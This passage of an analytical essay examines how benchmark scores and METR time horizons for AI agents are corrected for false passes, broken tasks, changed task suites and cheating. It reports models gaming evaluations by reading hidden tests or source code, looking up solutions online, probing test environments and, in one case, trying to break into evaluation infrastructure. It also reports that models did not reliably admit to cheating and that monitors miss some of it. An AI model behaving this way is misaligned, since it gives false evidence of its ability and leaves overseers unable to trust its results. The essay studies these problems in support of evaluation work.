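Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from imperfect test results. If $f$ and $r$ are both 10%, measured scores of 40% and 70% become 37.5% and 75%. The gain rises from 30 to 37.5 percentage points because constant error rates flatten the measured percentage trend.

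Audits of SWE-bench usually report a different rate, the share of passes that were wrong. If that share is $w$, and a share $v$ of the failures should have passed, then

$$p = m(1-w) + (1-m)v$$

This formula is simpler, but $w$ changes with the agent's ability even when the tests stay the same. If $f$ is 10% and there are no false failures, 29% of passes are wrong for an agent that really solves 20% of the tasks, compared with 6% for one that really solves 60%. A forecaster who measured $w$ on the newest agent and applied it to the whole series would correct the older scores too little.

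### Rescoring the passes

Several teams have looked for false passes by testing agents' published patches more thoroughly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered agents with the widest range of ability. The researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the original human fixes. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test only covered data missing from both, so a patch could pass even though it failed when only one input had missing data, and one did. The researchers also fixed the program that reads the test logs, because it had been misreading some test names.

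They found 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes on Verified, spread over 45 agents. The leader's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. Since the agents ranged from 0.4% to 55%, the corrected leaderboard also shows how the errors varied with ability:

| | Original score | Corrected score | Share of passes that were wrong | Share of real failures that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest agents | 51.2% | 50.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
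| Ten weakest agents | 8.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

The last column shows $f$, which was more than five times higher for the strong agents, presumably because their wrong patches were closer to correct and so more likely to pass the tests. This made the measured trend slightly too steep, but the correction shrinks the gap between the two groups by only 1.5%. In the same comparison on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark, the gap shrinks by about 4%.

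UTBoost probably missed most of the false passes, though. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three agents that scored between 53% and 62%. They noticed that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the scores by 4.5 points on average.

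They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix behave differently. It found such differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions did not specify what the code should do. Counting only the definite errors, they estimated that 11% of all passes were wrong and that scores were 6.4 points too high (the abstract says 6.2). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

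In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the Verified tasks. They first wrote tests for code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model produce wrong patches that looked right and passed every test, and wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 20% of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches (2,184 of 11,041) and lowered the average score by 14.6 points. The leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. The new leader scored 65.4%, so the top score fell by 13.4 points.

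They could strengthen a similar share of tests in a sample of 150 Pro tasks, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had reported low-coverage tests in fewer than a tenth of the Pro tasks. People who judge a test by reading it seem to miss many of the weaknesses that turn up when someone tries to get a wrong patch past it.

However, some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. In one Django task, the agent had to pass a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed a new test because they did not convert non-text passwords to text. The human fix did, but the *SWE-ABS* summary of the task does not mention such passwords. *SWE-ABS* treats this as a bug that the old tests missed. An auditor looking for overly strict tests might object that the issue never asked for the conversion. The same problem explains why Wang and colleagues could not classify 51 patches.

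Neither of these later studies gives much evidence about the rate of progress. Wang and colleagues examined only three agents. *SWE-ABS* rescored 30, but all came from the top of the leaderboard. To find out whether the errors grew, someone would also have to run the stronger tests on patches from the weak agents of 2023 and 2024.

### Rescoring the failures

Aggarwal and Hu looked instead for correct patches among the failures. In one of their examples, a Django task, a form for entering dates crashed when a user submitted a very large number. To resolve the issue, the form only has to stop crashing, but to pass the test, it must return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

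For each flagged Verified task, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened test requirements that the issue had not specified. The researchers accepted its changes only if the original buggy code still failed the tests and both the human fix and previously successful patches still passed. They then retested 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 agents, and 61% passed. If all of these passing patches were correct, each agent would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points.

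That is an upper limit, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Many of those they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges that had flagged the tasks, so it was partly checking its own verdicts.

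The *SWE-ABS* correction applies to passes and Aggarwal and Hu's applies to failures, so they can be combined. The top 30 agents averaged about 74% in the *SWE-ABS* study. Removing the suspected false passes lowers the average to 59%, and adding Aggarwal and Hu's nine points raises it to about 68%. If only the first correction is valid, the average is 59%, and if only the second is, it is about 83%. The two teams used the leaderboard at different dates, so their lists of agents may differ slightly, but what counts as a correct patch is a much larger source of uncertainty.

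### Would maintainers accept the patches?

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR used human reviewers instead of tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge (accept) each one into the project. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which patches were written by humans. They accepted only 68% of those fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets a score of 50%.

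The resulting scores averaged 24.2 points lower than the SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. Some were false passes because they did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench does not require good style, so these rejections show that the benchmark measures something narrower than useful work. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR does not conclude that models are unable to write acceptable patches.

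This is the only study in the group that reports a change in yearly gain. METR found that scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than SWE-bench scores, or 15.5 points more slowly without the 68% adjustment. Together, these figures imply that SWE-bench scores rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted maintainer scores by about 18. If so, about a third of the measured progress on these tasks did not translate into patches that maintainers would accept.

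The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about the level. The 9.6-point difference has a standard error of 5.5, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The results also varied by project. Maintainer scores rose more slowly than test scores for Sphinx and pytest, by 21 and 24 points a year, but 12 points a year faster for scikit-learn.

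METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Aggarwal and Hu's upper limit for such false failures is far higher, at roughly a third of all failures by the top 30 agents. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random, and its maintainers could reject a working patch for poor style, so there could still be many false failures by SWE-bench's own standard. If newer models' failures are more often false, as one would expect when the remaining tasks are mostly flawed, METR's method would underestimate newer models and exaggerate the slowdown.

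METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and eight minutes when scored by the maintainers, so the tests inflated its horizon by a factor of about six. But SWE-bench tasks do not vary enough in length to give a reliable doubling time. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling time ran from 158 months shorter under the tests to two months longer.

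## Rescoring runs in which the agent cheated

Time horizons for three OpenAI models are public under two scoring rules, one counting cheating as success and the other as failure. Dividing the first time horizon by the second gives the factor by which cheating alone inflates the result. That factor rose from 1.4 to at least 24 across the three models, which METR evaluated within about seven months.

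### METR's review

METR starts about 1,000 runs for each new model. Language models and a keyword search then flag runs that might involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. According to METR, several people check the flagged runs and decide their scores before anyone calculates the horizon.

For the November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating, and the monitor flagged 27. Reviewers decided that 14 of these were real cheating and scored them as failures. They rescored a run only if the cheating was unambiguous and had made the attempt look successful. The model's 50% time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the 95% interval fell from ten hours to six.

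GPT-5, which came out three months earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Without the review, the new model's measured horizon would have been 66% longer than GPT-5's instead of 20% longer.

### Why 14 runs mattered so much

The 14 runs were only 4% of those searched, but they had lengthened the horizon by 38%, or about half a doubling. A few runs can have this much effect because the logistic curve is flat. With METR's average slope of roughly 0.6, a model's success rate near the 50% point falls by only about 15 percentage points when the task length doubles, so raising the success rate by seven points lengthens the horizon by half a doubling.

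Seven points is still more than 4%, but false passes from cheating tend to fall on the longer tasks, since a model rarely needs to cheat on tasks it can already do. If all 14 were in the longer half of the runs, they made up 7% of that half. METR's earlier findings support the link between cheating and task length. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 METR study in which models cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's general task suite, but in more than 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of long AI research tasks.

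METR also had few tasks of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted each about four times, for a total of about 56 attempts, so four false passes would have raised its success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

(Broken tasks had the opposite effect on this model, and removing seven of them lengthened its horizon by 28%.)

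### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR added GPT-5.4 to its results page on April 10, 2026. The figures with and without cheating come from a weaker source, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news report that relays what an observer had shared. It gives a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The report wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own, so its numbers warrant some caution.

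If these estimates are right, whether GPT-5.4 held the record depended on how cheating was scored. With a horizon of 13 hours, it would have been slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had about 12 hours, but with 5.7 hours it was far behind.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model that it had run with the same agent software. In one task the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

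| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but a forecaster can't use it as evidence that the trend continued, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

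Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. So GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol set records, and belong on a trend line through the record-holders, only when cheating counts as success.

### What each treatment estimates

Forecasters usually want to know how often a model could do a task honestly. Let $c$ be the share of runs in which it cheats, $q$ its success rate in the other runs, and $x$ the success rate it would have had in the cheating runs if it had worked honestly. Its honest success rate would then be

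$$(1-c)q + cx$$

Nobody observes $x$, so each treatment is a guess about its value. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 40 of 100 runs and solves 30 of the other 60, so $c$ is 40% and $q$ is 50%.

| Treatment | Assumed value of $x$ | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0 | 30% |
| Discard | $q$ | 50% |
| Count as successes | 1 | 70% |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly. But the result still accurately measures how often the model does the work properly under these instructions. Someone who wants to delegate work to an agent may care more about this than about what the agent could have done.

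Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. It credits the model with work it didn't do, and the result no longer makes sense as a time horizon, because finding a flaw in the tests of an eight-hour task might take a skilled person ten minutes or three weeks.

Discarding the runs would be fair if models cheated at random. If they cheat mainly when they are stuck, $x$ is lower than $q$, and discarding the runs makes the models look too capable. Discarding also removes data unevenly. It left METR with no results for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model's horizon. The curve had to be fitted to the remaining results, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

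### Running the tasks again

Evaluators can learn more about $x$ by telling the model not to cheat and rerunning the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues did this with 22 models and 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to exploit a security weakness to find a hidden string of text. The agents had internet access, and solutions to the puzzles were online.

Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe version listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers checked all the runs for cheating, including unsuccessful attempts. Models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs at baseline, 18.6% with the standard instruction and 8.5% with the severe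 one.

The published counts allow a comparison of all three treatments with the reruns:

| Runs and treatment | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline, cheating counted as failure | 26.1% |
| Baseline, cheating runs discarded | 38.9% |
| Baseline, cheated passes counted as successes | 41.5% |
| Standard instruction, cheating counted as failure | 36.0% |
| Severe instruction, cheating counted as failure | 34.4% |

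If the instructions in the reruns changed nothing except the cheating, the models could solve about 25% to 30% of the tasks on which they had tried to cheat without cheating, compared with 39% of the others. Counting cheating runs as failures therefore scored the models too low on average, and discarding those runs scored them slightly too high.

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks at baseline but cheated in 11 of those passes, leaving eight honest solutions. With the standard instruction, it passed 20 tasks, none by cheating. Grok 4.20 passed four tasks under the severe instruction, three of them by cheating. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance. Claude Opus 4.8's increase of 12 honest solutions is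 much larger than that.

These results may not carry over to METR's tasks. At baseline, 96% of the cheating on Cybench involved searching the web for solutions, which a simple instruction can forbid. METR's tasks are mostly private, so a model would usually have to cheat another way. The severe instruction was also less effective against other forms of cheating on Cybench, and seven models that had not probed the test environment at baseline began to do so.

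There is still reason to expect clearer instructions to help METR. METR believes the prompts and exact wording of its tasks affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol overstep its instructions in ordinary coding work. According to Transformer, OpenAI blamed the model's overeagerness to finish the task and its tendency to read instructions too permissively.

A more reliable option is to repair the environment so the shortcut no longer works. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent may be able to look up the fix in newer versions of a project's code. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes this in its own tests on SWE-bench Verified. Cutting off access to the newer code prevents this cheating whether or not the model follows instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another benchmark, with no internet access, on which strengthening the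 environment reduced exploits by 88%.

Repairs should cover tasks that are impossible by mistake, since an agent can pass them only by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model tried so persistently to get into the evaluation infrastructure that it set off a security alert.

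Rerunning complicates the trend, however, because new instructions or a repaired environment make a new test, which at least some earlier models must also take. Where nobody has rerun the tasks, counting cheating as failure is the safest default, as long as forecasters remember that it may underestimate a model that cheats often.

### The effect on the doubling time

If METR had not screened out cheating, the trend would have looked much steeper. The last column below shows what share of genuine failures the tests would have to wrongly pass to produce each inflation factor. It uses the earlier formula for false passes, with a slope of 0.6.

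| Model | METR result | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Inflation factor | Doublings | Equivalent share of failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 | 0.5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 | 1.2 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | at least 24 | at least 4.6 | 47% |

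From November to June, the inflation grew by about 4.1 doublings, or 0.59 a month. If the true doubling time was four months, the unscreened rate would have been 1/4 + 0.59, or 0.84 doublings a month. Someone who trusted the unscreened scores would have thought that time horizons were doubling every 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

This calculation depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. With only the other two models, the inflation grew by 0.7 doublings in about five months, and the unscreened doubling time would have been about two and a half months.

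The horizon of over 270 hours is also far above the 16 hours that METR's suite can measure reliably. Such figures are so unstable because, in the formula, the inflation factor becomes infinite when the equivalent share of failures passed reaches 50%. The factor would be about 14 at 45% and about 92 at 49%. The share rose fairly steadily, from 12% to 26% to 47%, so the factor's jump from 2.3 to 24 doesn't require a sudden increase in cheating.

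Three models from one developer are limited evidence, and the figures for one of them are secondhand. METR also used different task suites, measuring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its original suite and GPT-5.6 Sol on the larger one. Without comparable figures for Claude models, which held several of the records in this period, nobody can tell how steep the unscreened trend would have been for the best models overall.

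METR's published trend does not need this correction because METR had already counted runs as failures when it detected cheating. The danger is greater for benchmarks that nobody screens for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of seven developers. Four of them evaluate cybersecurity capabilities, and none of those four reported checking the results for cheating.

The remaining error in METR's trend could be in either direction. Undetected cheating makes strong models look more capable than they are, but scoring detected cheating as failure may make them look less capable. If a growing share of runs involves cheating on tasks that the models could have done honestly, the measured doubling time will be too long.

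### Do newer models cheat more?

Broader comparisons do not show that more capable models cheat more often, although results from the three OpenAI models suggest that they do. AISI found that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, but more capable models showed no clear tendency to do so more often. It concluded that the rate depends substantially on how developers train their models. Kouremetis and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between a model's honest success rate and how often it tried to cheat.

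The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives some of AISI's cheating rates, each from 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. But on METR's tasks, the inflation factor for GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times that for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts to cheat, while the inflation factor depends on how many attempts succeed and on which tasks, so a cheating rate from one benchmark can't be used to correct scores on another.

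Older counts can also give a false impression that cheating has risen. CAISI found only four cases of agents solving Cybench tasks with answers from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In the later study by Kouremetis and colleagues, 37.1% of baseline passes on their Cybench tasks involved cheating. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but Kouremetis and colleagues also used a broader definition of cheating, counted searches that appeared aimed at finding the solution, and did not tell agents not to cheat in the baseline runs.

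The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table also includes figures for Claude and Grok models from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

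| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the newest and strongest models had the lowest cheating rates. Five months after METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading models hardly cheated in these tests. Luo and colleagues also found far less confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 than by Fable 5 when they compared SWE-Bench Pro runs.

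Gray Swan's definition is broader than METR's, though. It covers agents that cross boundaries they should respect, even when this wouldn't raise a benchmark score. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios also doesn't guarantee a low rate on METR's long tasks, where a model may struggle for hours before it finds a shortcut.

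If cheating did fall in late 2026, the drop would have distorted unscreened trends in the opposite direction. A model with no score inflation that follows one inflated by a factor of 24 has to be 24 times better to look equal. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the inflation factor kept rising after it went from 1.4 to 24, or that all models cheat at the same rate, so each model needs its own review.

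### Cheating that reviewers miss

Rescoring corrects only the cheating that someone finds. In METR's tests, its GPT-5-based monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. If it did equally well on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it probably missed at most one case beyond the 14 that reviewers confirmed. If it caught only half, it missed another 14. Rescoring those might have shortened the horizon by roughly another 30%, to about two hours.

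The true catch rate could be well below 95%. The test used examples that METR had already found, so it provides little evidence about kinds of cheating that nobody had noticed. A new model may also cheat in ways that earlier models did not.

Kouremetis and colleagues first used a language model as the judge, but it tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added an automatic search for suspicious commands and web queries, had the judge reconsider any disagreements, and gave the unresolved cases to a human reviewer. If METR's monitor has the same weakness, it will miss cheating mostly on long tasks, where false passes inflate a strong model's horizon most.

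Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds and warns that current detection methods may work less well as models become more capable.

If reviewers caught a smaller share of cheating over time, progress would look faster than it is, even if models cheated no more than before. Suppose that throughout a two-year period, cheating would double the measured horizon if none of it were caught, but the share of this effect that reviewers remove falls from 95% to 50%. The remaining inflation would grow from 0.05 to 0.5 doublings, so a true doubling time of four months would appear as about 3.7 months.

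Evaluators could measure how often a monitor catches cheating, without relying on past examples, by adding some deliberately impossible tasks to the suite. Kouremetis and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so any pass must come from a shortcut. Evaluators could leave such tasks out of the horizon calculation, count how many passes on them the monitor flagged, and repeat the check for every new model.

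## Removing broken tasks and changing the task suite

METR found broken tasks as well as cheating when it reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It read many of the runs in which an earlier version of the model had failed, to check whether the model was at fault. It often was, but some tasks assumed tools or access that the agent did not have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR identified seven problematic tasks among the 170 in its suite and recalculated the model's time horizon without them.

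The newer model's horizon rose 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same percentage, to nearly three hours, so the newer model stayed about 18% ahead. The faulty tasks had lowered both models' horizons by about 0.36 doublings without changing the measured progress between them. If horizons double every four months, the correction moves every milestone about six weeks earlier.

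That is weak evidence about the long-run trend, because the two models were so close in ability that the same tasks were likely to affect them equally. METR also calculated the horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent whose result on each task is the best any real agent achieved. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks, an increase of 56%. The composite is unrealistic because it combines the luckiest results and may include some cheating. Still, the larger increase suggests that the seven tasks may have lowered strong models' measured horizons more than weak models', which would have made progress look slower than it was. Refitting every model's curve without those tasks would test this and require no new runs.

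### The bias in reviewing only failures

METR called its procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failed runs. As in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the corrections could only raise scores.

Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 tasks of the same length. Two of its failures are on impossible tasks, and two of its passes are on tasks whose tests accept wrong answers. A reviewer who reads only the failures drops the two impossible tasks, which leaves 10 passes out of 18, or 56%. A reviewer who reads everything drops all four faulty tasks, which leaves 8 out of 16, or 50%. The original score was right because the errors cancelled, and reviewing only the failures made it too high. With METR's average slope, going from 50% to 56% lengthens the horizon by 29%, about as much as METR's correction did. A similar number of unnoticed false passes could therefore cancel that correction.

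Searching only one model's failures for faulty tasks can also favor that model, because the reviewer removes the tasks that hurt it and leaves those that hurt others. METR reduced this risk by reviewing GPT-5's failures in a similar way. It is fairer to select tasks and judge their instructions and tests before seeing any results, then remove the faulty tasks for every model. If a full review takes too much work, a random sample of passes and failures will at least show whether errors are more common among passes or failures.

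An evaluator can also repair a broken task instead of dropping it. Dropping takes less work because the old runs on the remaining tasks stay valid, whereas the old models have to attempt a repaired task again. But dropping a task also loses evidence, and how much depends on how many similar tasks remain. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the number in its family, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks. Removing one of the four reduces the family's total weight by only 13%, but removing a task that has no relatives removes all the evidence about that kind of work.

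### The January 2026 suite

On January 29, 2026, METR moved from its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, to the 228-task Time Horizon 1.1. METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and switched to different software for running the evaluations. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, which was too short for upcoming models.

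The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Opus 4.5's longer horizon explains little of the faster rate. Opus 4.5 came out almost 1,000 days after GPT-4, enough time for about six doublings at a doubling time of 165 days, or about seven and a half at 131 days. The 11% increase in Opus 4.5's horizon accounts for only 0.15 of the 1.5 extra doublings. This breakdown is not exact, because a fitted line depends on all the models, but most of the change must have come from other models, for instance because the early ones had lower horizons than before.

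Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, which uses the 228-task suite, suggests one reason why early models' horizons might change when the task suite does. Tasks hardly get harder for models between about 2 and 30 minutes, so METR's fitted curve is a compromise between different ranges of task length, and it depends on how many tasks the suite has in each range. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls between 2 and 30 minutes, as do the horizons of other early models on the trend line.

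Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, the larger body of work that the suite samples. Removing a broken task corrects an error in measuring that work. Adding sound tasks of a new kind changes the work being sampled, so the new horizon can differ from the old one even if both are accurate.

### The November 2026 suite

By February, the *Progress Report* already described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

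Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on November 20, with a second-generation suite called TH2. TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. He also reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

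Timing people on such tasks takes many hours of work. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task for the 1.1 suite. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours if everyone finishes, so 16 such tasks would need as much human work as all the attempts in the original time-horizon paper. Kinniment and colleagues therefore had good reason to use difficulty estimates alongside human timings. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the 1.1 suite depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so a new suite also needs its own check for cheating.

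The update also covers work that requires judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If an evaluator fitted a single curve to coding tasks and many tasks like these, the measured horizons would fall even though no model had become worse. Reporting the two kinds of work separately avoids this.

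### Faster progress or different tasks?

Published doubling times differ in both the suite and the period they cover:

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2019 to March 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 2024 | about 185 days | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 2.2 |
| 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
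| TH2 | up to late 2026 | about 110 days | 3.3 |

The fairest way to test the effect of changing the suite is to compare the old and new suites' estimates that start in 2023. Comparing the original headline doubling time of 212 days with the January 2026 figure of 131 days mixes the effect of the new suite with the effect of starting the trend in 2023 and including newer models. Between those two figures, growth rose by 1.1 doublings a year, from 1.7 to 2.8. About 0.5 of that increase appears on the old suite with the later start date and newer models. The other 0.6 comes from the change of suite.

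Part of the acceleration therefore predates the new tasks. The separate estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published five months before METR changed the suite. They are rough, like all slopes fitted to a single year. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models, not 185. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the acceleration.

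It is harder to divide the suite's share between the added tasks and the removed faults, though the January figures are suggestive. Removing seven faulty tasks had lengthened the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 28%, whereas the entire January change lengthened Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the flawed tasks that METR dropped in January had shortened Opus 4.5's horizon to a similar degree, then the added tasks or the new software must also have shortened it. In that case, the long tasks did not speed up the trend by inflating the newest model's result.

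Refitting the old runs without the flawed tasks would show the effect of removing them. Comparing old and new runs on the tasks in both suites would show the effect of the new software. Any remaining change would come from the added tasks. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can attempt at least part of this analysis.

The November figure is even harder to interpret. The drop from 131 days to 110 could mean that progress sped up during 2026, that the new tasks give a faster trend for the same models, or both. The news reports add to the confusion by giving the original chart's doubling time as four months, which was the figure for recent models. The headline figure for 2019 to 2025 was seven months. The new figure looks like a slight acceleration when compared with four months, but like a doubling of the pace when compared with seven.

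### Joining an old series to a new one

The safest way to continue a trend on a new suite is to run the old models on it as well and fit the line only to the new results. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so rerunning a long series is a lot of work. If that is too much, evaluators can rerun a few models and use them to convert the rest. For the models measured on both suites, they can fit

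$$\log_2(h_{\text{new}}) = a + b \cdot \log_2(h_{\text{old}})$$

If $b$ is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, $2^a$, and the doubling time does not change. Otherwise,

$$D_{\text{new}} = \frac{D_{\text{old}}}{b}$$

In January the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.26. A forecaster who knew only Opus 4.5's two results might have multiplied the whole old series by 1.11, which would have corrected the latest horizon but kept the doubling time at 165 days.

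The overlap therefore has to include weak models as well as strong ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are too similar for evaluators to estimate $b$ by comparing them. If a developer has withdrawn an old model, evaluators can refit its saved runs on the tasks the suites share and compare it with newer models on those tasks only. The conversion is also unreliable beyond the range of the overlap. If no model run on both suites has a horizon above ten hours, the overlap provides no evidence of how the suites compare at 40 hours.

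Forecasters should never combine results from different suites in one fit. Suppose the best horizon on an old suite doubles from two hours to four in six months, and true progress continues at that rate. A new suite gives every model a 50% longer horizon. After another six months, the next model has a horizon of 12 hours on the new suite, but would have had eight hours on the old one. A line fitted through 2, 4 and 12 hours gives a doubling time of 4.6 months instead of six. If the forecaster had rerun the earlier models on the new suite, their horizons would have been three and six hours, and the fit would have given the correct doubling time.

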